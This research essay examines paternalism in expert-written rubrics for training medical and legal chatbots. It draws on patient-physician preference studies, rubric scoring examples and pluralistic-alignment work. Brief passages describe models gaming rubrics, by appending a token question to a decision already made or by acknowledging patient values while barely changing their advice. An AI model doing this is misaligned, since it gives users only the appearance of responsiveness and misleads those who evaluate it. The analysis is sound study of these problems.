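The claim that users would defer if informed draws on the idea of informed preference, which holds that a person's interest lies in what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. If nobody can make him understand the danger in time, stopping him serves his interest, because he presumably doesn't want to fall. If he turns out to know about the damage and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) defines soft paternalism as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

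A related distinction is between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people use to pursue their own aims, for example by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist also overrules the aims, for example by forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to being safer. A rubric that requires the right dose relies only on weak paternalism, because nearly every patient wants a dose that works without harming them. A rubric that rewards the treatment a physician would choose, when well-informed patients might choose another, is closer to strong paternalism.

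People can also defer to experts without learning the facts themselves, as most airline passengers do. Some philosophers justify paternalism by asking what everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. People who know that they undervalue future benefits might accept a law requiring seat belts. A patient might likewise let an unknown physician decide which symptoms a chatbot should ask about, but is less likely to let that physician decide how much pain an extra month of life is worth.

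### Informed people who still disagree

Research on cancer treatment offers a partial test because some studies present the same options to physicians and patients. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 of these studies in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*. When people chose between described treatments, patients gave more weight to the health benefit and how the treatment was given, while physicians gave more weight to side effects. Other studies measured the point at which people would switch from one option to another.

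| Decision | Threshold | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal cancer: avoid removal of the rectum | Highest acceptable risk of regrowth in five years | 5% | 20% |
| Rectal cancer: avoid removal of the rectum | Lowest acceptable five-year survival | 75% | 60% |
| Endometrial cancer: add chemotherapy to radiotherapy | Smallest worthwhile gain in five-year survival | 5 points | 10 points |
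| Lung cancer: add chemotherapy | Survival that would justify it, against 5 years without | 5.9 years | 5.9 years |

The rectal operation leaves a patient with a permanent opening in the abdomen for waste, and to avoid that, patients would accept a five-year survival rate 15 points lower than physicians would. More medical knowledge probably wouldn't remove this difference, because the two groups were weighing the same outcomes. The patients with endometrial cancer also wanted more benefit than physicians did before accepting harsher treatment. But across the studies that asked such questions, patients were generally willing to accept more side effects or a smaller benefit than physicians were, and in lung cancer the two groups agreed. A rubric writer therefore can't correct for the difference with a simple rule such as "patients want less treatment". More than half of the studies used convenience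 samples, so the exact figures may not hold for patients in general.

Physicians may do better when asked to predict patients' choices. *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* compared physicians' predictions of what HIV patients preferred with choices that patients had made in an earlier study. The two matched closely. For instance, the weight on the largest gain in life expectancy was 0.74 in the patients' choices and 0.85 in the physicians' predictions, a difference well within the margin of error. But in three of the eight choices, at least 22% of the answers went to the less popular treatment, so even a physician who always predicted the majority choice would be wrong about roughly one patient in five.

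This suggests that developers who commission rubrics could, with little extra effort, ask specialists what their patients would want as well as what the specialists think best. However, the HIV study was about treatments, and physicians may be worse at predicting what patients want from a chatbot's answer.

### A rubric that discourages asking

A rubric can settle a choice between treatments for the patient. Suppose someone asks about a condition with two reasonable treatments. Treatment A works slightly better, and treatment B has milder side effects. A physician who would choose A writes a rubric that gives 5 points for recommending it, 4 for explaining its benefit and 2 for mentioning B. An answer that recommends A and explains its benefit scores 9. An answer that explains both treatments and asks whether the patient cares more about better odds or milder side effects scores 6.

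| Criterion | Weight | Recommends A | Explains both and asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends treatment A | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains A's benefit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions treatment B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Original score** | **11** | **9 (0.82)** | **6 (0.55)** |
| Asks what the patient values | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Score with the added criterion** | **16** | **9 (0.56)** | **11 (0.69)** |

The original rubric contains no medical errors, but it trains the model to decide for the patient. The added criterion reverses the ranking, and would do so at any weight above 3.

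Adding points for asking isn't enough, though. An answer that recommends A, explains both treatments and ends with a question would earn all 16 points, so the model could learn to attach a question to a decision it has already made. The physician could replace the 5 points for recommending A with a penalty of 5 for recommending either treatment before the patient has replied. That answer would then earn 6 of 11 points, while one that explains both treatments and asks the question without recommending either would earn all 11.

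For some requests, asking about the user's values is a mistake. A newborn with a fever needs a doctor, and stopping to ask would waste time. Even when a rubric leaves the choice to the patient, a specialist should decide which choices are open, because that takes medical knowledge.

A model that asks may also ignore the reply. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases, varying the patient's stated wishes, such as caring more about quality than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only about half a point to one point (0.13 to 0.27 of the largest possible change). Telling one model to list the patient's values before reasoning made the change slightly smaller.

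This was a small pilot with one run per condition, and some of the wishes may not have called for a different treatment. Still, a model could evidently meet a criterion such as "acknowledges the patient's preferences" without changing its advice much.

### What professionals owe their clients

Professional ethics rules divide these decisions between the professional and the client. Under the model rule reproduced in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about objectives, including whether to settle a case, and consult the client about the means. The Massachusetts comment on the rule, in *Scope of representation and allocation of authority between client and lawyer*, gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional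 obligations. In medicine, informed consent requires a physician to explain a treatment, its risks and the alternatives before the patient agrees to it.

A specialist can't follow these procedures through a rubric alone, because they finish it before hearing from any real user. A tenant facing eviction might want to stay, to leave with some money, or to keep a judgment off their record. A lawyer writing criteria for the tenant's question may have to assume one of these aims.

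Defenders of rubrics have replies that work for means, such as the correct deadline for a court filing, but are weaker for aims. They can say that a chatbot's answer is neither treatment nor legal representation, that the tenant still decides what to do, and that professionals also write guidelines for people they have never met. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation* also explains that a lawyer need not always pursue the objectives or use the means that a client directs, and that either side may end the relationship if talking can't resolve a fundamental disagreement. But a lawyer who disagrees with a client about aims has to talk to them, while a chatbot's user doesn't know that a lawyer's assumption shaped the answer.

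Whether such a rubric is paternalistic depends on what it makes the model leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only for their own good. Advice that a person can ignore usually doesn't interfere with them. But withholding information that a person has a right to is a clear case of interference under this definition, so training a model to omit treatment B for the patient's own good could be paternalistic.

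Including everything doesn't make an answer neutral. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that any way of presenting options makes some choices more likely, so someone has to decide on the presentation. They defend steering ("nudging") people toward goals those people already hold. A specialist who doesn't know a patient's goals can't be sure of meeting that condition.

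### The profession's own interest

Experts who sell credence goods can exploit the customer's ignorance, for example by recommending treatment that the customer doesn't need. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports on experimental markets with and without two safeguards that economists often study: liability, which makes experts responsible for solving the customer's problem, and verifiability, which lets customers check which treatment they received.

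Rubric writers have less reason to exploit users than experts who sell treatment do, because users don't pay them. But users of commercial chatbots usually can't read the criteria and have no claim against the person who wrote them. The remaining danger is that rubric writers share a habit, such as always giving points for advice to see a professional, which can serve the profession even if no writer intends it.

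Relying on users' ratings doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer profits when people enjoy the product and return to it. Publishing the criteria would allow some verification and let outsiders, such as tenants' groups, object to them.

### Criteria written by the public

Developers could also have users write some of the criteria. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a series of requests. Participants then rated six criteria per request from -10 to 10 and could add their own. After data cleaning, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained.

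The full version of the data keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. The researchers acknowledge that these often reflect the dominant views among participants.

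To score an answer with the full version, the researchers take each criterion the answer meets, multiply the criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and add up the results. If two criteria have the same average rating, one rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated by a single person. In a later test, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individually, they preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The two versions performed almost equally well.

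*CoVal* tests whether the criteria predict people's preferences, and Hitzig and colleagues don't report training a model on them. Its requests also concern contested social questions, on which anyone can have a view. Patients who wrote criteria about drug doses would have the same problem as patients who rate answers.

People with first-hand experience of a choice may know things about it that neither the general public nor physicians do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested, with 500 Americans, a way of combining people's values. The values of people with first-hand experience of an issue often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts in advance. By that standard, a patient who has lived with the side effects of treatment B is an expert on them. The paper covers collecting and reconciling values, but not training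 a model on them.

A rubric can also be specific to one user. *iRULER* (2026) lets people define the rubric that a model uses as they revise a text, and *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) tests rubrics learned for individual users on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines. People can judge such texts for themselves, so these methods would need separate tests on medical or legal advice.

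### Rewards for asking

Researchers have also used rewards for seeking context in training. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed important details from questions and listed them in a rubric. In their example, a question about chest pain omits the patient's age, medical history and other facts. The model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking about none of the missing details. It earns 0.8 for asking about some of them and 1 for asking about all of them. On the last turn, it earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer and loses 2 for asking another question.

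The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and report more accurate answers and more efficient conversations. But a language model played the user, and the missing details were facts with a known correct answer. Because a patient's values have no correct answer to check against, a judge could instead check whether the recommendation changes sensibly when the simulated patient's wishes change, using Basu's measurement as a reward.

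Real people seem to like being asked for context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that researchers adjusted, partly through reinforcement learning, to do this. In a randomized test, 130 people discussed their own health questions with it and with the ordinary model, without knowing which was which. They rated the adjusted chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. The two chatbots apparently also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the difference. The test measured people's opinions of the chatbots, not whether people made better decisions.

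Some tests of finished models already give credit for involving the patient. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation, and its instructions to the judge models favor letting the patient help choose between alternatives. With a general criterion like this, specialists don't have to remember the patient's choice each time they write a rubric. According to Vatanparvar and colleagues, only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable across conversations. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model asks about the patient's values, offers options and explains the trade-offs, but this is one of ten secondary measures, which don't affect a model's rank.

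### Keeping split judgments

A developer can also keep specialists' or users' disagreements in the training data. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting human ratings when training models. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output the most, by 0.242 on the paper's scale, and averaging the ratings did almost as well at 0.229. Majority voting, which discards the minority's ratings, achieved only 0.158. Picking one rating at random achieved 0.146, and using only unanimous ratings 0.039. The experiment measured toxicity, so the results may differ for professional advice.

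Keeping disagreement in the training labels can make a model worse on cases where people agree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ways to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on the full spread of people's labels matched people better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they treated more comments as contested than people did. A medical model with the same fault might present a settled question, such as whether a feverish newborn needs a doctor, as a matter of opinion.

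*RubricsTree* (2026) instead trained on a part of HealthBench limited to criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, because these give a steadier reward. These appear to be the same general criteria that physicians disagreed on in more than a fifth of cases when they marked actual answers, so physicians can agree that a criterion matters and still disagree on whether an answer meets it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording who disagrees with whom, and on which items, before deciding how a system should act on the disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes an existing method, jury learning, which models each rater separately and lets the developer choose how much weight each demographic group gets. Even a perfect model of a group can't show what one patient wants. If 60% of patients would choose treatment A, rewards that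 preserve the split (0.6 for recommending A and 0.4 for B) would still push the model toward recommending A to everyone. To make the model present both treatments and ask which the patient prefers, the developer would have to give that answer a reward above 0.6.
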